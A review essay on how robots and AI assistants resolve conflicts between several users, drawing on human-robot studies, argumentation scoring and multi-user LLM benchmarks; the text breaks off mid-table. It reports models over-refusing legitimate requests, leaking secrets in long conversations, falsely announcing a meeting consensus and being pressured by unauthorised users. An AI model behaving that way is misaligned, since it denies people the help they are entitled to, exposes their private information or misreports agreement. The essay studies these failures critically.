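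Jackson and Williams showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory. In one video, a man told the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. A control group saw the same exchange about *inspecting* a computer. Before and after the video, participants rated on a seven-point scale how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot considered it.

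Both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the order to knock one over, a large effect. Jackson and Williams conclude that the robot's question weakened the norm, but acknowledge that the man's order alone could have done so. The control group heard neither a harmful order nor a question about one, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A third group that heard the order followed by a refusal would help. The study also measured only ratings just after a ten-second video, so it does not show that anyone would behave differently.

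The result still matters for disagreements, because a robot's best response to one is often to ask a question. If Ana tells the robot to throw away "the folder" and it asks whether she means Ben's blue one or his red one, it implies that she may throw away either. The robot would do better to check first whether Ana has any say over the folders, and then ask whether Ben has agreed.

### How a robot should refuse

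Wen et al. (2024) gave GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, eight scenarios in which someone told a robot to break a social norm, and it refused in most cases. The wording of a refusal also matters, and may be harder to get right than the decision to refuse.

Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, asked 31 people to play a team member who makes improper requests while a colleague is out of the room. The requests ranged from revealing the colleague's payment code to playing a harmless prank. The robot answered in one of four styles. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things* (2026), repeated the study online with 200 people who watched videos. These are the average ratings out of 7:

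| Style of the robot's answer | Effective, 2024 | Effective, 2026 | Appropriate, 2024 | Appropriate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt: the request is wrong and unacceptable | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.76 |
| Formal: apologises and cites a duty to the team | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.85 | 6.14 |
| Familiar: calls the person "friend" and hints | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Vague: expresses surprise at the request | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.62 | 5.14 |

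In both studies, people preferred the two direct styles. Mott and colleagues argue for "bounded proportionality", the idea that a robot should always be direct but should be harsher about worse requests. The evidence for directness is good, although each style had only one wording, which could explain some of the difference. The evidence for adjusting the harshness is weaker. In the larger study, the most effective style did not depend on the request, and the result for appropriateness was inconclusive. A polite, formal refusal would have been a good choice throughout.

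The formal answer was "on this team, we don't ask such things", which works when the team agrees. If the robot told Ana "in this household, we don't move Ben's papers", it would present Ben's demand as a norm that she has never accepted. The robot could be just as direct, and truthful, by saying "Ben has asked me not to move his papers".

Sometimes a robot has both a moral and a practical reason to refuse. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), showed 97 people videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. Each participant saw three of these orders and chose the best refusal for each, which gave 291 choices:

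| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| None | 20 |

Participants wanted the moral reason in 89% of cases, regardless of how wrong or difficult the action was. A robot that mentions only its weak arm suggests that it would throw the coffee if it could. A robot that tells Ana it can't reach the papers invites her to hand them to it.

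However, Hanson and colleagues found that participants considered all the orders wrong, even the one with the empty cup, and say that less widely accepted norms need further study. Most of the research on refusal has the same limitation. It shows how a robot can defend a norm that nearly everyone holds, but gives little guidance on refusing an ordinary request from Ana because Ben objects. Briggs and Scheutz raise the possibility that a robot could avoid anything that *any* moral viewpoint considers wrong. In the flat, that would give a veto to whichever of Ana and Ben was quicker to call the other's wishes immoral.

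### Whom ownership and rank favour

Dividing authority by ownership or rank favours people who already have power. Suppose Ben is Ana's lodger, and Ana owns the flat, the table, the shelves and the robot. Under a strict ownership rule, she decides almost everything. On a ward, the hospital owns the beds and the robot, so a patient, who may own a phone and some slippers, would decide very little. In the poll, fewer people supported Emma's request when somebody else had bought the robot, although her health and her wishes were the same.

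A robot that has to infer who owns what may rely on stereotypes. Hashimoto and colleagues' system uses each person's family role and occupation as clues, and one of their examples describes a woman as a mother and homemaker. A language model might use such clues to assign her the saucepans and her husband the computer, regardless of who owns them. The robot would ask only if it was unsure, and a stereotype could make it confident enough not to ask.

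A robot's refusals can also strengthen a hierarchy. Hanson and colleagues cite Williams's argument that many robot designs reinforce oppressive power structures by default, and that robots' power to persuade adds to the problem. Some participants in Mott and colleagues' 2026 study had similar concerns. They wanted to know whether the robot had a manager's authority over the team, who could hold it to account, and whether it would report what people said to it. About 20 of the 200 mentioned the robot collecting or sharing data. If a robot refuses improper requests and reports them to a supervisor, a junior nurse could see this more as surveillance than as ethical behavior.

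One reply is that weaker parties often do worse without an ownership rule. Baxter's rule protected Xuan from the person giving the orders. If Ana's sister moved in and the robot followed the majority, the two sisters could have it recycle Ben's papers over his objection. An ownership rule protects his papers however many people he lives with, and it protects a lodger's single box of letters as firmly as a landlord's furniture.

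This reply works for personal belongings but not for the robot itself, or for rank. In those cases, a designer could limit which decisions an owner or a superior controls. The owner of a care robot could decide when it charges and which rooms it cleans, but not what Emma drinks. A ward manager could set the robot's rounds but not have it search a patient's bag. Decisions that mainly affect one person's body, privacy or belongings would stay with that person by default, even if someone else paid for the robot or outranks them. Someone still has to set these limits, and powerful people will probably have the most influence over them. But people can see and dispute written limits more easily than a single rank for each user, which some tests of AI assistants use.

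Norms that bind everyone, including the owner, also limit the owner's power. They help most against orders that almost everyone condemns. They do little to settle everyday disagreements, such as when a landlord wants the table kept clear and a lodger wants to leave things on it.

Ownership therefore seems a good basis for a few firm protections, but a poor one for running a household. The robot should not read or throw away Ben's papers on Ana's orders, even if she bought the robot and owns the flat. But this protection doesn't settle whether the papers can stay on the table through dinner, because Ana and Ben both eat there and each may have a good reason for what they want.

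## Weighing the reasons users give

Ana may want the table clear for dinner because guests are coming, and Ben may want his papers left there because he has just sorted them into piles. A robot that knew these reasons could compare them, instead of counting demands or looking up who owns what. Civit, Andriella, Sierra and Alenyà describe a way to do this in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*. Their example is a robot that assesses frailty in older people by leading them through physical tests, such as a balance test. When a test goes wrong, the care recipient and the caregiver may disagree about whether to repeat it.

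### From reasons to scores

The method comes from computational argumentation, a field of AI that represents arguments as points in a diagram, with arrows showing which arguments support or attack others. If the care recipient says "I'm short on time", this supports "do not repeat" and attacks "repeat". One person's argument can also support or attack another's. For example, the caregiver's argument that the tests won't take extra time attacks the care recipient's argument that a family member is waiting.

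The robot adds arguments from its own observations. If the person loses their balance or holds onto something during the balance test, the robot adds the argument that they may fall, which attacks "repeat" and supports "do not repeat". The robot can therefore change its decision during a session without retraining.

The robot first checks whether there is a conflict at all. Each user can want an option, reject it or be indifferent to it, and the researchers define three types of conflict:

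- One person wants an option that another rejects. Ana wants the papers moved and Ben does not.
- Two people want different options. Ana wants the papers on the sideboard and Ben wants them on his desk.
- Two people reject different options. Ana won't have the papers on the table and Ben won't have them on the floor.

In the last example, the sideboard might suit both of them. Under the paper's written definitions, that is not a conflict, and the robot would choose the sideboard. But the paper's algorithm tests for conflicts first, so a robot programmed to follow it literally would pick the option with the highest score, even if someone rejects it. It would be safer to look for an option that nobody rejects before weighing anything.

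To weigh the arguments, the robot gives each one a base score b between 0 and 1, which represents its strength before any other argument affects it. The options start out equal, at 0.5 in the paper's examples. For each argument, the robot then adds up the strengths of its supporters and subtracts the strengths of its attackers. The result is E, and the argument's final strength is:

b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²), if E is above 0

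b − b × E² / (1 + E²), if E is 0 or below

Support pushes the strength towards 1 and attack pushes it towards 0. An argument with no supporters or attackers keeps its base score.

Suppose the caregiver has one reason to repeat the test, with a strength of 0.8, and the care recipient has one reason not to, with a strength of 0.6. For "repeat", E = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so E² / (1 + E²) = 0.04 / 1.04 = 0.038 and the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.038 = 0.52. The roles are reversed for "do not repeat", which ends at 0.48, and the robot repeats the test. If it then detects a fall risk with a strength of 0.7, the choice flips:

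| | E for "repeat" | "Repeat" | "Do not repeat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two users' reasons | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| With the fall risk | 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Every argument here supports one option and attacks the other, so the option whose arguments have the larger total always wins. The rest of the formula affects only the margin.

This has two advantages over the methods in earlier sections. The robot can tell the caregiver which argument changed its decision. Users also gain nothing by repeating a reason, provided the robot recognises it as the same one, so Ana could not win by telling the robot about the guests twenty times.

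### What the robot decides in the frailty test

Civit (2026), in *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, did not test the method with users. Health professionals and care recipients helped draw up the arguments in design sessions, and the researchers also drew on observations from earlier experiments, but every decision in the paper was calculated. User studies are planned.

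The researchers switched the arguments on and off in every possible combination, with all base scores at 0.5, and counted the robot's decisions:

| | Combinations | Repeat | Do not repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the care recipient wants to repeat** | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| With a fall risk detected | 120 | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Without the fall-risk arguments | 4 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
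| **Only the caregiver wants to repeat** | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| With a fall risk detected | 245,760 | 11.7% | 85.4% | 2.9% |
| Without the fall-risk arguments | 8,192 | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

These percentages don't predict how often a real robot would repeat a test, because each combination counts once, however unlikely it is. Any one of four signs triggers the fall-risk argument, so it appears in 15 of every 16 combinations. A quarter of the 262,144 combinations are impossible, because they say that the care recipient both has and has not reported very bad physical health.

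In a sensitivity analysis of the cases where only the care recipient wants to repeat a test, the researchers varied the base score of the fall-risk argument from 0 to 1. As the score rose, the robot repeated tests less often, until it never did so after detecting a risk. According to the formula, it reaches that point at 0.5, the score used in the table. At 0.5, the care recipient can at best tie, and only if the robot has seen a single sign of risk, someone is available to watch for falls, and the caregiver has given no reason. At 0.49, the care recipient would win all four ties. The robot's perfect caution in the second row therefore depends on a score that nobody chose for its effect on safety.

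The robot is less cautious when the caregiver, rather than the care recipient, wants to repeat the tests. Suppose the care recipient held onto something during the balance test, which gives the fall-risk argument a strength of 0.6. They also say they don't feel safe doing the tests, which has a strength of 0.5. But they did not report very bad health in the questionnaire, and in the researchers' diagram this counts against their statement and lowers its strength to 0.4. The caregiver gives three reasons for repeating, each with a strength of 0.5. The arguments for repeating total 1.5 and those against total 1.0, so "repeat" wins by 0.60 to 0.40.

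The robot would thus favor a caregiver who believes in second chances over a frightened person at risk of falling. It can't force anyone to stand up, but it could press them to. As argued in the previous section, decisions about a person's own body should stay with that person. Under that rule, if the care recipient refused, the robot would rule out "repeat" before weighing any reasons.

### When the scores are equal

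Ties are common when all base scores are the same. For example, if the caregiver and the care recipient each give one reason and there is no fall risk, the two options tie. The paper leaves the next step to the designer. The robot could choose the more efficient option, or it could ask the users for more feedback, add their answers to the diagram and recalculate.

Asking for more reasons is a better default than breaking ties by a fixed rule, which can favour the same person every time. Leaving Ben's papers alone takes less effort than moving them, so a robot that broke ties by efficiency would always side with Ben. But Ana and Ben may each supply another reason and still be tied, and asking favours whoever is better at thinking of reasons. The robot could instead tell them that their reasons are evenly balanced and ask them to settle the matter.

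The robot asks only when the scores are exactly equal, which will rarely happen once people have different base scores. In one example from the paper, a caregiver gives a full waiting room as a reason and scores it 0.9, and the robot decides against repeating by 0.52 to 0.48. When some patients cancel, the caregiver lowers the score to 0.6, and the robot decides to repeat by 0.505 to 0.495. The algorithm counts both conflicts as resolved, although few people could say whether their reason deserves 0.6 or 0.7. A robot that asked whenever the scores differed by less than, say, 0.05 would have asked both times.

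In *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, Civit, Stower and colleagues (2024) list other ways a robot could respond to a conflict. It could wait until the users agree, pick one preference at random, follow an expert, look for a compromise, or alternate between preferences in proportion to their weight. In their example, which resembles the poll case of Emma and her drink, a nutritionist wants someone to have less sugar, and that person asks the robot for a soda. The robot could offer water, then tell the nutritionist that the person accepted the water but seemed unhappy, which might lead to an agreement on a few sodas a week.

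They ran no experiment, and they leave open how each response would affect people's trust in the robot or their relationships with each other. If Ana and Ben can't agree on a decision that comes up every evening, alternating seems a sensible way to break the tie. The argumentation method can't produce such a compromise by itself, because it selects only from options that someone has entered.

### Who sets the base scores

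Base scores raise the same problem as the weights on norms, since whoever picks the numbers can decide the outcome. The researchers suggest that a caregiver's arguments about health might deserve higher scores than a care recipient's, but acknowledge that this could put the caregiver's preferences ahead of the care recipient's autonomy. Even if the scores differed only slightly, say 0.6 for each of the caregiver's reasons and 0.5 for each of the care recipient's, the caregiver would win every dispute in which both gave the same number of direct reasons and nothing else affected the result.

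Users could set the scores themselves by ranking their reasons. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) converts such a ranking into base scores. In its example, a robot feeding someone who can't eat independently has to decide how fast to go. Eating slowly is less stressful and avoids a small risk of swallowing problems, but it is boring and leaves less time with a visiting niece. With every base score at 0.5, "fast" wins by 0.505 to 0.5. If the user ranks safety first, relaxation second and enjoyment last, the scores might become 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and "slow" wins by 0.54 to 0.45.

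The designer sets the highest and lowest scores, and the function spaces the other scores between them. With limits of 0.9 and 0.1, three ranked reasons get 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A user can also say that one reason matters *much* more than the next. If a user says this about the top two reasons, and "much more" means a gap three times as large, the scores become 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1.

Civit and colleagues designed this for one user. With two, it would usefully stop either from gaining by giving everything a high number, because both people's scores would have the same limits. But those limits would also hide differences in how much people care. If Ben's strongest reason is that he will miss a tax deadline and Ana's is that she finds the table ugly, both reasons get 0.9. Users could still exploit the ranking by declaring ties. Ranking three reasons honestly gives a total of 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.5,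 but claiming that the top two matter equally gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9.

### Winning by adding reasons

A user can win by giving more reasons. The researchers prove that adding an argument for an option improves its position against the alternatives, except in extreme cases such as a score that has already reached 1. They present this as a strength because it lets the robot respond to new information, but it also means that even a bad reason helps. In the worked example, after the fall risk reversed the decision, the caregiver could reverse it again by adding six weak reasons of strength 0.1 each, for a result of 0.505 to 0.495.

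How the robot links the reasons matters as well. Suppose the caregiver has two reasons of 0.5 for repeating the test. The care recipient is short on time, has another appointment and has a family member waiting. The researchers' diagram treats the appointment and the family member as support for being short on time, which raises that argument to 0.75. If the robot entered them as three separate reasons, they would total 1.5:

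| How the robot enters the care recipient's reasons | Total | "Repeat" | "Do not repeat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reason with two supporting it | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Three separate reasons | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The care recipient has said the same things in both cases. In the paper's analysis of a case with every argument active, each argument aimed directly at an option changed that option's score by 0.11 to 0.15, while the arguments behind them changed it by at most about 0.01. Someone who understood this would present every detail as a separate reason.

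The frailty robot limits padding by having both people choose from a prepared list before the session. This seems a good precaution, although nothing stops them from choosing every item that helps their side. It would be harder to arrange at home, where nobody has prepared a list of reasons for moving papers. The researchers expect a robot working on its own would need software, possibly a language model, to extract arguments from what people say. That software would determine whether Ana had given one reason or three.

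The order in which users give their reasons can matter too. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) describes a game in which two players take turns adding arguments until one of them can no longer get the outcome they want. Players benefit from keeping their arguments private, because an opponent can't prepare replies to arguments they haven't heard. If Ana could see Ben's reasons before giving her own, she could add just enough to beat them. Collecting both people's reasons before revealing any of them would prevent this.

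*A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, identifies when people can do no better than argue truthfully under a rule that accepts or rejects arguments instead of scoring them. The scoring method can't guarantee that truthful arguing is the best strategy while invented reasons count as much as true ones. The method's designers suggest adding a safety layer to detect manipulation, but they have not built one.

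### Reasons people keep to themselves

The care recipient may say they are short on time when they are really afraid of falling in front of a stranger. The robot can check some claims against its own observations, but it can't see whether the person has another appointment. A false excuse can lead it to the wrong remedy. If the caregiver replies that the test takes only a minute, the care recipient will still be afraid of falling.

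Other people will give no reason. In this method, the robot uses preferences to detect a conflict, but only arguments affect the scores, so a bare "no" has no weight. If Ben wants his papers left alone because they include a letter about his health, he has to tell the robot about the letter or find another reason. When the robot explains its decision, one option that Civit, Stower and colleagues list is to tell each user the reason behind the other's preference. This would be useful if Ana's reason is that guests are coming, but it could expose what Ben wanted to hide. The robot should ask each person which reasons it may repeat, and it should give a plain refusal some weight.

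Civit wants users to be able to contest the robot's decisions, and proposes that the robot warn them how a change to the arguments would affect future decisions and wait for their confirmation. This would help people correct mistakes, such as a fall-risk warning caused by someone steadying a handbag, but it would also show them which reasons to invent. The benefit probably outweighs the risk in a home, where Ana and Ben can challenge each other's stories, but less so on a ward where the users have never met.

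### Predicting how a user wants a conflict handled

A robot could avoid asking for reasons by learning from earlier choices. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a household-robot system that does this for interruptions caused by other people. The system distinguishes four situations: an object the robot needs is missing, another person is using the space or object, an object is in the wrong state (such as a closed door), and another person tries to talk to the robot or give it orders.

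Before using the robot, the user looks at 20 example conflicts, five of each type. For each one, they pick one of four responses and rate its urgency on a three-level scale. When the robot later detects a conflict, it sends the scene and the user's five choices for that type to GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, which summarises the user's preferences and picks a response.

To detect conflicts, the system compares the scene with stored examples, and passes unclear cases to a smaller vision-language model that the researchers had trained for the task. They collected 1,759 samples of conflicts and normal activity and kept 224 for testing:

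| | Correct overall | Correct when there was a conflict | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 50.0% | 5.0 seconds |
| Trained model alone | 87.3% | 77.2% | 2.0 seconds |
| Full system | 87.3% | 77.2% | 1.8 seconds |

The trained model produces all of the improvement in accuracy, and the stored examples only save a little time. Li and colleagues do not describe using separate data to tune the system's thresholds, so its accuracy in new homes may be lower than reported.

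The test covers only whether the system notices a conflict. Li and colleagues built an interface where users can rate GPT-4o's predictions of their choices, but they report no ratings or accuracy figures. So there is no evidence yet that five examples are enough to learn how someone wants a conflict handled.

The system also learns only the preferences of the user who set the task. In the paper's opening example, a user has told the robot to put an apple in the sink, where someone else is washing their hands. The robot could wait its turn or use a different sink, but Li and colleagues think it should send the person away if the user is in a hurry. It doesn't consider what the person at the sink wants. Similarly, if Ben told the robot to stop while it was clearing the table for Ana, it would use Ana's past choices to decide whether to ignore him.

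The robot could collect 20 choices from Ben as well and predict what he and Ana each want. This would show where they disagree, but the robot would still need a rule for choosing between the two predictions. Argumentation at least provides such a rule, and Ana and Ben can inspect it. The robot could also combine the two approaches by having a language model suggest which reasons probably matter to each user, then asking the users to confirm those reasons before weighing them.

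### When a model of two users hides their disagreement

An earlier system did combine predictions for two users. Hornby and Bongard (2015) describe the method, which they developed with Bernatskiy, in *Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems*. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a wall to reach a target. It learned through an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the better controllers and makes random changes to copies of them. The algorithm often got stuck on controllers that made the robot walk up to the wall and stop, so the system also showed users pairs of attempts and asked which they preferred.

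The system trained three neural networks to predict the users' choices, one for each user and one for both together. If the joint network could reproduce everyone's choices, the system assumed that the users agreed, and it relied on that network. Otherwise, it gave each attempt the higher of the two users' predicted scores.

The researchers tested this with programs in place of people. One kind of simulated user always preferred the robot that had moved further right, and the other preferred the one further left. Each run lasted 30 minutes:

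| Simulated users | Runs in which the robot got round the wall | Time the system relied on the joint network |
|---|---|---|
| One | 53 of 300 | none |
| Two who agreed | 86 of 300 | 69% of generations |
| Two who disagreed | 25 of 300 | 53% of generations |

The system did better with two users than with one when the two agreed, but worse when they disagreed, partly because it often failed to detect the disagreement. It never showed both users the same attempt, so the joint network could fit their opposite choices as if they were consistent.

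Taking the higher score is also a poor way to settle a disagreement about norms. If Ana's predicted score for an arrangement is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1, the arrangement gets 0.9 and beats a compromise that both would score at 0.7. Taking the higher score makes sense when the robot is exploring, because it can try both users' ideas and see which one gets it round the wall. Of the 25 successful runs with opposing users, at least ten went right and at least nine went left. But trying both users' arrangements can't show whether Ana or Ben is right about the papers.

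The failure to notice disagreement is easier to fix. Hornby and Bongard point out that the joint network could not have fitted the opposing choices if both users had judged at least two of the same attempts. A household robot that asks Ana only about plates and Ben only about papers could make the same mistake, so it should ask them both some of the same questions.

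## AI assistants that serve several users at once

Like Ana and Ben's robot, language-model assistants increasingly serve several users at once. OpenAI began piloting group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, and according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025), people could add up to 20 users to one conversation. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes work with AI as changing from a single-player to a multiplayer experience. But most assistants learned from conversations with one person at a time, so they may repeat the mistake of Hornby and Bongard's system, which often modelled two opposed users as if they agreed.

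### One "user" role for everyone

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role that shows its source. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that training data normally puts all human requests under a single "user" role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines this role as input from end users or a catch-all for other data the model should see.

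If Ana and Ben share a chat, the application has to put both people's messages in the user role and add their names as ordinary text. This is better than the robot algorithm that left out the teacher's identity. But the model still has to work out from the text how many principals it has (people whose instructions and interests it should serve) and what each wants. If the application doesn't check the names, Ben could also impersonate Ana by starting a line with her name.

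Training reinforces the assumption of a single user because it usually gives each answer one score for how much people like it, regardless of who they are.

### Testing assistants with a fixed ranking

Yang and colleagues treat serving several people as choosing an action a. Each user i has a weight w_i and gets a benefit U_i(a) from the action. The best action is the allowed one with the largest total Σ w_i U_i(a). Suppose moving the papers is worth +6 to Ana and −8 to Ben. If both weights are 1, the total is −2, so the assistant should leave the papers where they are. If Ana's weight is 2 instead, the total is +4, so it should move them.

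Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, avoids the question of who should set the weights by giving the assistant a fixed rule in each of three office scenarios:

| Scenario | Rule | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Several people give instructions | The person with more authority wins, and the assistant carries out all compatible requests | Selection: whether it accepts the right requests. Execution: how many checkable requirements it meets |
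| People ask for secret information | Only people on a list may have it | Privacy: the share of unauthorised people who get nothing secret. Usefulness: the share of authorised people who get what they asked for |
| People arrange a meeting | The time must suit everyone who has to attend | Success: the share of conversations that end with a valid time |

In one example of the first scenario, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt the development of a new model and draft an announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog. Users' authority ranges from 1 for an intern to 10 for the most senior executives, and under the prompt the assistant must give priority to the user with the higher number. An execution requirement might limit a report to fewer than 100 words, which a program can check.

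The selection score, called F1, is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the number the assistant accepted plus the number it should have accepted. An assistant that should accept four requests, but accepts only three of them and one it should have refused, scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Obeying the wrong people lowers the score, as does ignoring a request it should have accepted.

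Muses-Bench tests whether a model obeys a stated rule, not whether it can learn a community's norms. The assistant never has to find out what the staff demand of each other or whether they accept the chief executive's authority. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work, and warn that the benchmark's fixed hierarchy is not a recommendation. If Ana and Ben had the same authority, the rule would not settle their disagreement.

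### Whether conflict causes the mistakes

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. The best at choosing whom to obey were Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 97.3 out of 100, and GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which both scored 96.9. GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1, mainly because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have.

Models were worse at carrying out the instructions when users made competing requests:

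| Model | Execution accuracy, compatible requests | Execution accuracy, competing requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that conflict between users substantially impairs execution. But the two columns come from different scenarios, 187 with compatible requests and 368 with competing ones, and the second set may contain harder requests. The researchers also ran a control that can help check this, in which they gave four older models the same requests with only one user present. In the competing scenarios, that user was someone with the highest authority.

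| Model | From compatible to competing, all users present | From compatible to competing, one user present |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9% to 73.6% | 87.3% to 66.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4% to 77.3% | 86.4% to 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% to 49.7% | 61.0% to 55.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0% to 60.2% | 66.9% to 71.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still show all or most of the fall when nobody disagrees with the user, so the requests were probably harder. Conflict seems to matter much more for the two weaker models. The control did not include GPT-5.6-Sol or GLM-5.3, so their smaller falls may have little to do with disagreement either.

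The researchers also gave the four models a verified list of who everyone was and a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, and made no clear difference to the other two, so clearer rules in the prompt are evidently not a reliable fix.

Another control shows that a model may judge authority by job title even when told otherwise. Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the people with the most junior titles and told the models that authority came from being in charge of the task. Three of the four models handled this well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. An assistant with this tendency might follow a consultant's instructions over those of the nurse responsible for the rota.

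### Keeping secrets and arranging meetings

In the second scenario, the assistant guards something like a salary database. Some users try to get in by claiming to have permission, applying pressure or playing a role. A model can get a perfect privacy score by refusing everyone, so the usefulness score is needed as well:

| Model | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
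| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never revealed a secret to the wrong person, but it failed to help about four in ten authorised people. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful and leaked more. Yang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, although GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so the trade-off does not have to be large.

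Privacy also got worse as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A household assistant would have far longer conversations, and Ana might learn about Ben's letter from the hospital just by repeatedly asking why he wants his papers left alone.

The models behaved differently when other people were present, even though the list of authorised users stayed the same. GPT-5.2 gave authorised users what they needed 99.5% of the time when each was alone with it, but 60.3% of the time when several people were in the conversation. It protected privacy better in groups, scoring 100, compared with 68.1 when an unauthorised user was alone with it. This suggests that the model was responding partly to how suspicious the whole conversation looked, when it should have checked each person against the list.

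Meetings were the hardest scenario. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of conversations. It succeeded in 85.2% when people gave their full availability at the start, but in only 75.0% when it had to ask for some of it. Success also declined as groups grew. In one conversation, Llama-3-70B, an older model, proposed Wednesday at 10:30, and a participant replied that this was impossible because of critical maintenance. The model still announced a consensus and booked the meeting for that time.

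Yang and colleagues tested what made meetings difficult by replacing the participants with one organiser who answered from everybody's calendars. With the same calendars, the success rates of four older models rose by 15 to 32 points, so keeping track of separate people seems harder for these models than finding a free slot. Some of the difference may come from the language model that played the participants. Using a weaker model in that role lowered success by 3 to 28 points, so GLM-5.3's 80.1% is not a good estimate of how often it would succeed with real colleagues.

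### Loyalty to one person while talking to another

Some assistants act for one person in a conversation with someone else, for example by phoning a company to dispute a bill. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested whether such assistants stay loyal to the person they represent, the principal. In each test, the principal briefs the assistant, which then talks to a counterparty who wants something different and is played by another language model.

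In one example, the assistant is selling a used car for $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 but does not want buyers to know this. Li and Shi distinguish six ways to fail:

- The assistant reveals the minimum price.
- It gives in when the buyer threatens to walk away.
- It hints that the owner is keen to sell.
- It keeps the secret in conversation but includes it in a listing or email that it drafts.
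- It mishandles a third party's confidences, for example by naming the other witnesses to an incident.
- It refuses the owner's own legitimate requests, such as summarising the owner's notes.

Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 cases with three different prompts and repeated the tests five times. Nine of the models failed less than 20% of the time. GLM-4.6 failed in 46% of conversations, GPT-5-mini in 53.6%, GPT-5 in 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%. The three worst models refused legitimate requests in 67% of conversations and leaked information in only 3%, while the nine best refused legitimate requests in 14% and leaked information in 12%. The gap in overall failures depends partly on the choice of cases, because Li and Shi deliberately included many in which refusing was the mistake.

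Li and Shi also wrote a prompt with seven rules for staying loyal, such as treating the counterparty as a stranger whose urgency may be a tactic. The rules made no significant difference for the nine better models as a group, and they tended to make the three over-cautious models worse. They also created a new problem. In 9 of 12 test conversations, the assistant mistook its own principal for the counterparty and refused to help. This fell to 3 of 12 when Li and Shi added a tag to each message that identified which of the two was speaking. The tag still worked when the counterparty tried to fake one.

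The result comes from only twelve conversations, but it fits with Muses-Bench, where the messages already carried names. The secrecy scores there changed little whether the name came before a colon, in a sentence or in a formal tag. An assistant seems to benefit from knowing who is speaking, regardless of how the application formats the name.

Li and Shi argue that every current method faces a trade-off between leaking information and refusing too much. As evidence, they report five failed attempts to train small models to avoid it. These failures suggest that the trade-off is hard to avoid, but they can't show that a better method is impossible.

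An assistant that two people share should not be loyal to only one of them, although a negotiator should be. If the assistant treated Ana as its principal and Ben as the counterparty, it would succeed by withholding information from Ben and holding to Ana's position however hard he objected. The robot system that learned only from the user who set the task had the same fault.

### One shared assistant or one each

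Ana and Ben could each have their own loyal assistant and let the two work things out. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared this arrangement with a single assistant that serves everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four settings, and in each setting the users wanted more of some shared resource than there was:

- **Research jobs.** Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for using an AI model.
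- **Software changes.** Four programmers want their changes tested and merged before a deadline, but there are only one or two test machines.
- **A clinic.** Urgent patients need appointments on a day that is already full, so the assistant has to move a routine patient and find that person another time.
- **Group orders.** Up to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

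The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible total. The clinic rows show how often the assistant both booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the routine one.

| Setting | Opus 5, shared | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, shared | Sonnet 5, one each |
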